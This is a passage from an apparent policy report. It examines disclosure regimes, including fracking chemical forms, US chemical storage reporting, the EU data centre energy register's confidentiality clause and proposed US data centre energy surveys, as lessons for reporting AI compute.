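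Underhill and colleagues report that the share of forms with a gap rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, and that the weight of withheld material quadrupled to nearly 3 billion pounds a year. The increase in weight is less serious than it sounds, because much of it came from proppants, the sand or ceramic grains that hold the cracks open. Jobs also grew, with the median job using about six times as much water by the end of the period. Excluding proppants, the change in total weight was not statistically significant.

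In their data, excluding proppants, companies marked 149,141 entries as secret in 2014, or 5.4 per job, and 43,595 in 2022, or 3.4 per job. The average form had fewer gaps, although a larger share of forms had at least one. One "proprietary" entry can cover several chemicals, so the drop may only mean that companies started grouping them.

Konschnik and Dayalu found that the withholding rate did not seem to depend on what each state's law required. Enforcement did affect whether forms were filed on time. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports that more than 70% of forms in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi were late. In Colorado, more than a third were late in 2012, but the share fell to 5% shortly after regulators announced they would start enforcing the deadline.

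### Listing ingredients without tying them to products

Companies mainly fear that a rival will work out a product's formula. Halliburton, an oilfield services company, sells a corrosion inhibitor that contains isopropanol, methanol and several other chemicals. A traditional form lists these under the product's name. The "systems approach" splits the form into two lists, one of products and one of every chemical in the fluid, with no link between them. The public can still see that methanol went into the well, but a rival cannot tell which product it came from.

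Konschnik and Dayalu found that companies using this format withheld only about a quarter as many ingredients. But companies rarely used it: Trickey and colleagues count 1,036 such forms out of 73,899 before 2016. Companies that volunteered for a format designed for fuller disclosure also probably intended to disclose more anyway.

In April 2016 FracFocus made the systems approach its default, which allowed a better test. From July to September that year, 76% of forms in the new format had at least one ingredient withheld, against 93% of traditional forms. By the last three months of 2018 the rates were 88% and 85%, so the advantage had disappeared. Trickey and colleagues also followed individual operators. Those that switched completely went from withholding ingredients on 92% of their forms to 78%. Those that never switched went from 98% to 95%, possibly because the updated website had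 begun to flag invalid codes. On these figures, switching lowered the rate by about ten percentage points for a while, mostly among a few operators.

California got a much larger effect by combining the format with a ban on withholding ingredients. Since 2014, operators there have had to report every ingredient to the state regulator, including those a supplier considers secret, and the public list does not tie ingredients to products. Companies claimed secrecy on 8 of California's 2,253 forms between 2014 and 2022, and all eight were for offshore wells or jobs that began just before the ban. Elsewhere the format protected the recipe just as well, but companies could still hide ingredients. Nationwide, they did so on 82% of the forms that used the format between the 2016 change and the end of 2018.

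Colorado passed a similar law in 2022. It removed the trade secret exemption and made manufacturers responsible for detailed disclosure, since they know what is in their products. PSR Colorado's *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret In Colorado* (2025), a report by health and environmental campaigners, found disclosures for only 39% of the 1,114 wells that the law covered. According to the press list kept by Physicians for Social Responsibility, a local newspaper reported in July 2025 that compliance had risen as a result of the report. Oldham (2025), in *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part Two*, calls the disclosures made under the law an unprecedented look at what goes into the ground.

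A compute law could borrow the idea behind the systems approach by making public the total computation a developer used in a year, without breaking it down by model. The fracking experience suggests this would be worthwhile only if developers lost the right to withhold the total.

### Cleaner water and copied recipes

Despite these gaps, the state laws seem to have reduced pollution. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2024), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, measured salt in rivers and streams, because waste water from fracked wells is very salty. After states introduced disclosure rules, salt concentrations fell by 9–14% and stayed lower, mostly because operators polluted less for each unit of oil or gas, with fewer spills of fracking fluid and waste water. The researchers attribute the improvement to public pressure, and argue that the rules helped local movements to organise.

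A state that adopts a disclosure rule may well tighten its other drilling rules at about the same time, which is the obvious alternative explanation. Still, salt in rivers is a good measure here because trade secret claims don't affect it, whereas a company can lower its reported use of a toxic chemical by marking the chemical as secret.

That caution does apply to another finding by Bonetti and colleagues, that operators used fewer hazardous chemicals after the rules took effect. The economist Robert Fetter separately reached a similar conclusion about toxic ingredients. Some of the reported decline may be real and some may come from operators withholding chemicals as trade secrets, and the forms alone are not enough to separate the two.

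The trade secret exemption left the effect on water largely intact, probably because public pressure on companies did not depend on knowing every chemical in the fluid. Even from an incomplete form, anyone could see which company had fracked which well and when, and campaigners could use that information.

The companies' fear of imitation turned out to be justified. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) studied shale gas wells in Pennsylvania, using the complete recipes from before disclosure and the date each later recipe became available to rivals. Once recipes were public, firms' choices of chemicals converged in a way that suggests copying. Firms that chose carefully whom to copy got more productive wells. The most productive firms, which others copied most often, experimented less.

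Disclosure helped the firms that copied but weakened the leaders' reason to innovate, and Fetter and colleagues think its net long-run effect could be positive or negative. The American factories in Tomar's study also examined their rivals' figures, but their copying cut emissions, which was the law's purpose, while the better wells in Pennsylvania were a side effect of disclosure.

An AI developer could fairly cite this study against publishing the details of a training run. The study is a weaker argument against publishing a single compute total, which is more like the volume of water on a fracking form than the recipe for the fluid. A breakdown of compute by training stage would fall somewhere in between.

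### Stored chemicals: Tier II reports and risk management plans

Security is the other common reason for secrecy, and it has shaped two American reporting duties for stored chemicals. The first comes from the same 1986 Act as the Toxics Release Inventory. By 1 March each year, a site must file a hazardous chemical inventory, known as a Tier II report, with the state, a local emergency planning committee and the fire department. It covers most hazardous chemicals that the site held in quantities of 10,000 pounds or more at any time in the previous year. For listed extremely hazardous substances, the threshold is 500 pounds, or lower for some of the most dangerous. The report gives the chemicals' amounts and their locations on the site.

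Members of the public can ask the state or the local committee for a copy. The Act already has a modest security exemption that lets a firm ask the authorities not to disclose exactly where on the site a chemical is, though neighbours can still learn what is there and how much.

The second duty, under the Clean Air Act, covers roughly 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of about 140 especially toxic or flammable substances. Each must give EPA a risk management plan that describes the site's accident history, safety measures and emergency arrangements, along with a worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the firm assumes that its largest tank empties in ten minutes, calculates how far a dangerous cloud would travel, and estimates how many people live within that distance.

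### Reading rooms

EPA intended to put the plans on the internet when the first ones arrived in June 1999. The FBI and the chemical industry objected to publishing the scenarios, and that August Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted them from freedom of information requests while the government studied the risk. A rule issued in 2000 restricted public viewing to about 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors must show identification, may take notes but not make copies, and can see scenarios for only ten sites a month, plus those in their local area.

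After the attacks of 11 September 2001, EPA also took the rest of the plans off its website. People could still request them, and a non-profit website, the Right-to-Know Network, republished them.

There is a serious case for keeping worst-case scenarios secret. A searchable national file of them would in effect be a list of targets, ranked by the number of people an attacker could hurt. The Department of Justice concluded in a 2000 assessment that posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of an attack. Neighbours need to know only about their local plant, and emergency services can have the whole file. Hardly anyone with a legitimate purpose needs to rank plants nationwide by potential casualties, except perhaps researchers and journalists, who could apply for access.

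That conclusion has little evidence behind it and rests mostly on reasoning about what an attacker would find useful. In 1997 the FBI arrested Ku Klux Klan members who planned to blow up a gas plant in Texas, but this was two years before the first risk management plans existed. Nobody has publicly traced an attack on an American plant to the parts of the plans that the Right-to-Know Network republished. This isn't conclusive, since the most sensitive part, the scenarios, never went online in full. The evidence is stronger for keeping a national list ranked by potential casualties off the internet than for hiding which chemicals a named plant holds.

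### Texas after the West explosion

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the small town of West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The depot's last Tier II report had listed up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, which can explode in a fire. The depot's risk management plan covered only ammonia, because the risk management programme does not cover ammonium nitrate. The worst case in the plan was a ten-minute leak of ammonia gas.

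The authorities therefore had the crucial fact on file and did not act on it, so publication alone might not have saved anyone. Publication did help afterwards, when Reuters journalists used Tier II data from several states to estimate that at least 800,000 Americans lived within a mile of a site storing ammonium nitrate.

Texas responded by restricting public access to the reports. In 2014 the attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that a state homeland security law required the health department, which then held the reports, to withhold them. Abbott suggested that residents could drive around and ask companies what they stored. Under federal law, residents could still request the reports from their local committee, but these committees are run by volunteers and some barely function.

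A general security exemption is risky because it is most likely to cover the most dangerous sites. People in Texas could still read about a plant's routine releases in the Toxics Release Inventory, but it became harder for them to learn about stored chemicals that might kill them.

### What EPA has done since 2024

In March 2024 EPA issued a rule on chemical accidents that let people within six miles of a plant ask the operator for safety information, and it opened an online tool for looking up the less sensitive parts of risk management plans. The scenarios were still available only in the reading rooms. Industry groups objected on security grounds, and in 2025, under the Trump administration, EPA took the tool down.

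EPA is now rewriting the 2024 rule. The Office of Management and Budget lists the aims as avoiding duplicate requirements, matching federal workplace safety rules more closely and cutting unnecessary burdens. Meanwhile, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, cites an increase of nearly 50% in recent years in chemical releases that killed or injured people. Public access to fracking information has also shrunk, without any security argument. EDGI's *EPA Removes Study on Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing From Website* (2026), a post by a group that monitors federal websites, reports that on 9 September 2026 EPA removed several web pages about its own study of fracking and drinking water.

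EPA created the 2024 tool on its own initiative, so it could shut it down without asking Congress, much as it now proposes to end most greenhouse gas reporting. The right to see a Tier II report, by contrast, is written into the 1986 Act.

### Batteries and diesel at data centres

Data centres already have to file Tier II reports, because the duty depends on what a site stores and not on its industry. The Toxics Release Inventory generally does not cover them. The two usual triggers are diesel for backup generators and the sulphuric acid in lead-acid backup batteries. Sulphuric acid is on the list of extremely hazardous substances, so a site must report it once its batteries hold 500 pounds in total. Diesel must be reported from 10,000 pounds, or about 1,400 gallons, which a single large generator burns in roughly ten hours.

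Telephone companies also keep rooms full of batteries. In 1998 one of them, GTE, settled with EPA after disclosing hundreds of its own violations, many of which were failures to report battery acid and diesel at its telephone facilities.

A Tier II report also gives a rough idea of a data centre's size. The hypothetical site described earlier, which draws 168 MW while training a model, would need about 280,000 gallons of diesel to run for 24 hours without the grid, assuming 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. That is about 2 million pounds, 200 times the reporting threshold. But a site half as large with two days of fuel would report the same amount, and neither report would show whether the chips were training a model, serving customers or standing idle.

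## The European Union's data centre energy register

Since 2024 the EU has required data centre operators to report each site's electricity and water use to a central database. Officials can use these reports to judge a site's size instead of estimating it from its diesel tanks, but the public sees only totals and averages for whole countries.

The duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in September 2023. Article 12 requires member states to make data centre owners and operators publish information on each site's energy performance, except anything protected by trade secret law. It also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to run a public database of aggregated figures. The Commission set the details in a delegated regulation, which it writes itself and which the European Parliament and national governments can veto but not amend.

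### What each site has to report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024) applies the reporting duty to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kW. Five of the Nvidia racks described earlier would exceed that, so any site that trains large AI models is far above the threshold. Operators file a separate report for each data centre, even when several share a campus. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due every 15 May for the previous calendar year.

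The report gives the site's name, owner, municipality and opening date, along with its floor area and installed IT power. The main figures are the year's total energy use, the share that went to computing equipment, water intake, reused waste heat and renewable energy. The database uses them to calculate four ratios:

| Ratio | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness | Total energy ÷ energy used by computing equipment |
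| Water usage effectiveness | Water intake ÷ energy used by computing equipment |
| Energy reuse factor | Waste heat reused ÷ total energy |
| Renewable energy factor | Renewable energy ÷ total energy |

Operators also report the capacity of their servers, which is the closest the register comes to measuring computing power. The consultancy EY and two research institutes assessed the first round of reports in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). They suggest that this indicator may have been too vague, and that it could not capture the performance of servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. A compute register would need a definition of capacity that works for those servers.

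### How the site figures became confidential

The European Commission published its first draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), for comment on 11 December 2023. Article 5 provided for publication "in an aggregated manner, at Member State and Union level", but had no rule for requests about a single site. EU law lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information it holds, and the authority can refuse on commercial grounds only after weighing the public interest in releasing it. A resident could therefore have asked how much water a nearby data centre used, and might have got an answer.

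Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked the Commission to keep information about individual data centres confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that both proposed the same new clause in early 2024 and that the final text of March 2024 included it almost word for word. Article 5(5) requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classifies all of this information as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information, so officials do not assess requests for it case by case.

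In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the figures for individual sites. According to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*, the official also wrote that the Commission had received various requests from the media and the public, and that "all these requests have been so far refused".

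The Commission denies copying the lobbyists' wording, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). It told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by British barristers, notes in the Commission's defence that the consultation went well beyond these two organisations and that the Commission turned down other changes they wanted. But the December draft does not support the claim about confidentiality. It provided for publishing only totals, and the ban on officials releasing anything else was added after the consultation.

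### The reasons for secrecy

In the reasons reproduced by Landmark Chambers, Microsoft said it feared that competitors and campaign groups would use access requests to obtain raw data. Figures for electricity and data traffic, it argued, would show rivals where demand was strongest and so where to invest. Microsoft also argued that an attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and that server data more detailed than monthly figures could show whether an attack was working.

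The security argument hardly applies to most of the register. Operators report one figure for a whole year, and an attacker cannot learn anything from it about an attack in progress. The bandwidth point was more serious, but in March 2026 the European Commission proposed dropping the data traffic indicators in its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026). The draft would also exempt sites that serve only defence and civil protection, but it kept most of the confidentiality clause, which is based on commercial interests, not security.

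Commercial confidentiality is a better reason for withholding some figures than others. Colocation companies rent space to customers who bring their own servers. If a colocation company had to publish the energy use of the computing equipment in its building, anyone who knew the building's capacity could estimate how full it was, which would help rivals and tenants negotiating the rent. That could justify withholding one or two indicators for colocation sites, but it does not seem to justify withholding the amount of drinking water a company takes from the public supply.

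Schmidt and Joyner report a further reason, citing sources close to the Commission. Officials feared that operators would stop reporting, despite their legal obligation, if each site's figures became public.

### Who reported in the first round

By 20 June 2025, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) had reported for the first round. Schmidt and Joyner put the share at 36%, and The Journal's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an Irish version of the same investigation, puts it at 38%.

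| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Other 20 states | 718 | 127 | 18% |
| **EU** | **2,199** | **770** | **35%** |

None of these percentages is a true compliance rate. The consultants took most of their estimates of the number of data centres from an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and they could not tell how many of the listed sites were above 500 kW. Of the 770 reports, 608 came from sites that recorded a capacity above the threshold, and the rest came from sites that were smaller or gave no capacity. If 1,500 of the 2,199 sites had to report, for example, 608 reports would be a compliance rate of 41%. No national government could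 supply a full count of the data centres on its territory, so nobody knows which ones are missing from the register.

The consultants judged 76.8% of the reporting sites reliable. The Commission's figure of 80% probably comes from the same check, since the consultants flagged 151 sites, about a fifth of 770. On either figure, the EU has roughly 600 usable reports, covering little more than a quarter of its estimated data centres.

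The test that caught the most errors divides the energy a site's equipment used in a year by the equipment's rated power. The result is the number of hours the equipment would have run at full power, which cannot exceed the 8,760 hours in a year. The consultants flagged 183 sites on this test, mostly for results below 50 hours or above 8,760.

The published averages fail a similar check. The median site has 1,287 kW of equipment, and the median equipment energy use is 5.4 million kWh, equivalent to a plausible 4,200 hours or so at full power. The averages are 17,075 kW and 15.5 million kWh, equivalent to only about 900 hours. Just 55 sites reported more than 10,000 kW, so a few operators probably entered their capacity in the wrong unit and inflated the average capacity.

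In a public register, outsiders can find such mistakes. ProPublica's reporters discovered false emissions figures in EPA's data because they could look up the plants. In the EU only officials can see individual entries, so anyone using the averages has to trust that officials have removed the errors. Under the Commission's March 2026 draft, operators would see a warning when they enter an implausible number, similar to the checks in EPA's greenhouse gas tool, and national authorities would have time to check the reports.

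### Would publication stop operators reporting?

Operators submitted the first reports with a legal guarantee of secrecy, but most of the estimated data centres still did not report, so confidentiality was not enough to get the data in. The consultants list several other causes, none of which is fear of publicity. Some governments were late or had no working system, many operators had trouble with a new website, and colocation companies often did not have the figures because their customers' contracts kept them private. More than half of the sites that did report were colocation sites.

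The differences between countries also suggest that secrecy affects reporting less than national administration does. The same confidentiality clause applied everywhere, but Germany got reports from 73% of its estimated sites while the rest of the EU got them from 25%. Part of the gap is due to Germany's own Energy Efficiency Act, passed in November 2023, which set a lower reporting threshold of 300 kW and so brought in small sites that would not have had to report elsewhere. The Journal reported that Ireland missed the directive's first two reporting deadlines because its government was late in writing the rules into national law.

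The Commission could still be right that publishing each operator's figures would have reduced reporting even further, and no member state is known to have tried it. But American experience suggests otherwise. Thousands of US sites kept reporting their greenhouse gas emissions for publication by name through years in which EPA took no enforcement action. If EU operators did refuse to report, governments could fine them, which is a more direct remedy than withholding the figures of those who comply.

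Publishing only national totals also works badly when few sites report. The consultants had no usable data from six countries. In Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta only one site reported, so a national total would be that site's figures. Estonia sent ranges instead of numbers for its three sites, and the consultants left them out. The Journal found no aggregated data for Ireland for 2023 or 2024, although Irish data centres used more electricity than the country's urban homes in 2023.

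A fairly large share of sites reported in Germany and the Netherlands, but the consultants' study gives only anonymised results for both, and the Commission's instruction to keep site figures secret applies to their authorities too. It is unclear whether either government publishes figures for named sites under its own law. Germany also sets limits on the same indicators, requiring existing data centres to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030.

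### The legal case against Article 5(5)

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, and in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the committee that oversees compliance with the treaty and could not recall a comparable case.

The Convention allows authorities to protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and take the public interest into account. Landmark Chambers cites two decisions on whether a government can weigh the public interest once for a whole category of information. In a 2010 Dutch case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities must weigh the interests in each case, although lawmakers may give them criteria to help. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee later found Slovakia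 in breach because its nuclear regulator had declared whole categories of information confidential, with no possibility of release. Article 5(5) looks very similar to the Slovak regulator's declaration.

A separate argument is that, under the Convention, commercial secrecy cannot block the release of information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* notes that the EU's own rules on applying the treaty also put disclosure of emissions ahead of commercial interests. The US Clean Air Act has a similar rule for "emission data". But most of the register is not about emissions in the ordinary sense, because the carbon dioxide from a data centre's electricity is released at a power station elsewhere. Waste heat and generator exhaust are closer to the ordinary sense. The objection to blanket secrecy is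 therefore stronger than the emissions argument, since it also covers electricity and water.

In May 2026, 35 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking her to remove the confidentiality clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They argue that Article 12 of the directive makes publication the rule and secrecy the exception, while the delegated regulation does the reverse. The Commission's reasoning in the regulation's preamble is thin. The Commission notes that the directive protects trade secrets and calls for an aggregated database, and concludes that everything operators report must stay confidential. But the protection of trade secrets justifies withholding only actual trade secrets, and the call for an aggregated database concerns what the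 database displays, not how officials answer requests.

Article 5(5) also binds only the Commission and governments. Operators must still publish their own information under the national laws that implement Article 12. If member states enforced that duty, people could collect many of the figures from the companies, though only one website at a time.

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and asked the Commission for a sample of the database. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes the response as a "wall of silence". In late September 2026 the newsroom complained to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee that the secrecy breaches the public's rights to information, to take part in decisions and to go to court. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made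 a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) explains the complaint.

The earlier rulings give the complaint a good chance of succeeding, but success would not make the database public. The committee can find that the EU has broken the Convention and recommend changes, but it cannot strike down a regulation. According to Transparency International EU, the committee has found the EU in breach of other parts of the Convention five times, and two of those cases are still open.

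### Labels for individual data centres

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that will make some information about individual data centres public for the first time. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, each reporting site gets an electronic label with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The scheme also covers waste heat reuse, clean electricity generated on site, and a site's ability to adjust its demand when the grid is under strain. The database will generate the labels from the reports operators already file, so operators will have no extra paperwork.

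The grades measure efficiency, not size. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), part of the March draft, sets class A at a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or less, class B at up to 1.25 and class C at up to 1.35. The hypothetical training site described earlier, with 140 MW of equipment and a ratio of 1.2, would get a B, as would a 500 kW server hall with the same ratio. At full load all year, the training site would use about 1,470 GWh and the server hall about 5 GWh. Someone worried about the local grid could not tell from the grade which of the two was planned.

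Lighthouse Reports' main criticism is that the labels leave out how much electricity and water each site uses and how much heat it gives off. The March draft would keep all of that confidential. It exempts only the information on the label, and only "in the form in which it appears on the label".

The renewable energy figures are also open to doubt. A company can buy a guarantee of origin, a certificate showing that a generator somewhere produced a unit of renewable electricity. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) criticises the scheme on this point. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Linklaters, explains that the basic indicator accepts electricity from any connected part of the European power market, even if it was not generated when the data centre used power. A stricter indicator requires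 new generating capacity and electricity generated at the time of use, but the label shows it separately.

The average German site in the first reporting round used 14.1 million kWh and counted 12.4 million of it, or 88%, as renewable. Certificates covered about 98% of that renewable share. On-site generation supplied about 7,300 kWh, roughly 0.05% of the electricity used.

Industry dislikes the scheme for other reasons. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association CCIA, makes its main complaint in its title. The complaint has some merit. A site in Seville needs more energy for cooling than one in Stockholm, and evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses more water, so improving one grade can worsen the other. The March draft responded by attaching a document to the label that explains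 the figures in light of local conditions such as climate. Operators would presumably prefer a scale that took climate into account.

The draft would also let operators get a label for a data centre that has not opened yet, based on the performance they expect after two years. That could help planners, but it would also let developers show local residents an official grade before anyone had measured the data centre's energy use.

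Many people would use fuller figures. *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that more than 100 groups planned protests in 15 European countries in November 2026 to demand a halt to new data centres. These groups have a motive to act and some power over planning decisions. They can learn from the label whether a site is efficient, but not how much electricity or water it uses.

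The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object to the scheme, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). WeMove Europe's campaign *Write to MEPs* (2026) asked supporters to email a group of MEPs urging them to object by their 9 November deadline, and to name Article 5(5) in particular. The two months were due to end in late November unless either institution asked for an extension. At the start of December it was not clear whether either had objected or asked for more time. If the scheme goes ahead, the first labels will appear in 2027, and the Commission plans a review by the end of 2028.

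The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centres, which may matter more than the labels. Its public consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and it plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). US states similarly used the toxics inventory to set numerical goals for cutting releases. Officials can set such standards and goals without publishing figures for individual sites, but more than a third of sites must report, and more than four in five of their figures must be correct.

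## Data centre energy reporting in the United States

No federal law requires an American data centre to report how much electricity it uses, although its owner must report the diesel and battery acid on site. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also finds no binding federal energy standards for running a private data centre. Planners therefore work from estimates. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres' share of US electricity demand will rise from 4.4% to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, which is a wide margin for planning new power stations.

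### Three pilots and a promise

On 25 March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, launched three pilot surveys. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency had identified 196 companies with data centres in those areas, and asked each company to report on at least one of its data centres (EIA, 2026).

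Responses to the EIA pilots were voluntary. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people the same questions, and getting it takes months. EIA ran the pilots under a standing approval for testing questionnaires, which allows only voluntary responses.

In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) used a faster emergency process to get approval for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are much like data centres. The mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas industry group sued, and within weeks EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

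On the day the pilots began, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked EIA for a mandatory annual survey. In their letter, which Warren's office published, they noted that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 already lets the agency require energy data from companies. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April, promising a second round of pilots in at least three more states and the completion of both rounds by 30 September. He added that "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)". Warren's office announced the news under the title *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), which was premature because EIA had only said it planned to develop a survey.

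The pilots can show which questions companies are able to answer, but not how much electricity the sector uses. A company that reports on one site will probably pick one with good records, and Abbey wrote that the answers would not count as official statistics. The list of questions included annual consumption, on-site generation, cooling, floor area, server metrics and power usage effectiveness, though each site got only some of them.

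### Form EIA-872

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed a permanent version, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872). Each data centre with an IT capacity of at least 1 MW would receive it every year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The threshold is twice the EU's 500 kW, but still low enough to include many sites that have nothing to do with AI.

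EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, which would take 12,200 hours and cost about $1.16 million. Each response would take 8.7 hours and cost roughly $830. EPA estimates that reporting a single chemical on the Toxics Release Inventory's Form R takes about four times as long. Companies that spend billions of dollars on their buildings will find it hard to sustain an objection to the cost.

EIA did not state in the notice whether companies must answer, although it has the legal power to make them and Abbey planned in April to use it. Whether the survey is mandatory matters more than anything else in its design. In the EU, where reporting was a legal duty, only about 35% of the estimated number of data centres reported in the first round. EIA has more experience of running surveys than most European energy ministries, but a voluntary form would probably not get a much better response.

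The notice also does not list the survey's questions. If EIA keeps to the topics in the pilots, the survey will measure electricity and buildings but collect little data on computation beyond whatever server metrics it includes.

EIA is accepting comments until 26 January 2027 and must then send the form to OMB for approval. It says it will run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026. It is also proposing a similar annual survey for manufacturers.

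### Why the results would be secret

EIA would publish only totals and averages because of the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which governs data that an agency collects under a promise to use it only for statistics. Officials may not release such data in a form that identifies the respondent unless the respondent consents. They also may not use it for other purposes, including regulating, investigating or prosecuting the respondent. An official who deliberately discloses the data risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

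A statistical agency makes this promise because it depends on honest answers that it mostly can't check. A company that expects its figures to be used in a dispute over electricity rates or a planning hearing has a reason to distort them. If the law prohibits such use, answering honestly does not harm the company.

However, Form EIA-872 would keep a site's figures from other regulators as well as from neighbours. EIA could not give them to EPA or a state utility commission, whereas the EU's confidentiality clause at least lets European officials use them. This is a serious loss, because in several of the cases described earlier, much of the effect of reporting came from officials using the data.

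A total can also reveal the figure for a single site. If a state has one data centre of 140 MW and four of 2 MW, one company accounts for about 95% of the state's 148 MW, and anyone who sees the total can estimate that company's figure to within a few per cent. Statistical agencies normally withhold such totals, so local figures are most likely to be missing in places with a single giant AI site, where people most want them.

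The survey would still be worth having because researchers can apply to EIA for approval to use its confidential data. A few years of measured figures would also provide a baseline from before any public register opens, which the toxics inventory never had.

EIA decides for each form whether to keep the answers confidential. It publishes the answers to some of its other surveys by company name, and Yang and colleagues' study of power plants relied on Energy Department figures for named plants. EIA has to decide before it collects the data, because it cannot withdraw a promise of confidentiality afterwards.

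### Reports from utilities and grid operators

Electricity suppliers already meter every data centre on the grid, so lawmakers can get figures from them without asking the operators. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill mainly about faster permits for energy projects, takes this approach. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that the bill would require utilities to state their electricity sales to data centres separately on Form 861, an annual EIA survey (EIA, 2025). The form currently divides sales into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, so it does not show how much electricity data centres buy.

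The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Boudreaux 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). On 2 December it was waiting for President Trump's signature (DiGangi 2026, *Permitting bill heads to Trump's desk as Democrats eye additional reforms*).

A supplier's bills are more reliable than an operator's estimates, and 1,400 data centres would not have to fill in anything. But Form 861 would record only what utilities sell. The same bill makes new data centres of 20 MW or more pay the extra costs they impose on the grid. In *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026), a tech industry official said that tougher terms for connecting to the grid could push some developers to build their own off-grid power systems. A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines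 would be missing from the utility's figures but would burn just as much fuel. The bill itself encourages this kind of leakage. Form EIA-872 could detect it, since the pilots included questions about on-site generation.

Grid operators want more specific information in the form of a list of their largest customers. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, including Virginia, proposed such a registry in July 2026. Aton (2026) reports in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that large users could have their power curtailed during shortages. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, has since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of an American legal article. The same summary says that the North American Electric Reliability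 Corporation (NERC), which sets technical rules for the grid, has proposed reliability standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines. NERC had issued its rarest level of alert over data centres in May.

The Energy Department wants PJM to go further. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, describes a filing in which the department urges PJM to track whether each project opens or its developer delays, shrinks or cancels it. If PJM's members build a power station for a data centre that never opens, the department would like the customer who requested the power to pay for the station.

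A registry like this is a good example in American energy policy of information that supports a decision somebody already makes. PJM has to decide whose power to cut in a shortage and who pays for new plants, and it can do both without publishing anything. A registry can therefore work well without giving residents any information.

### The bills before Congress
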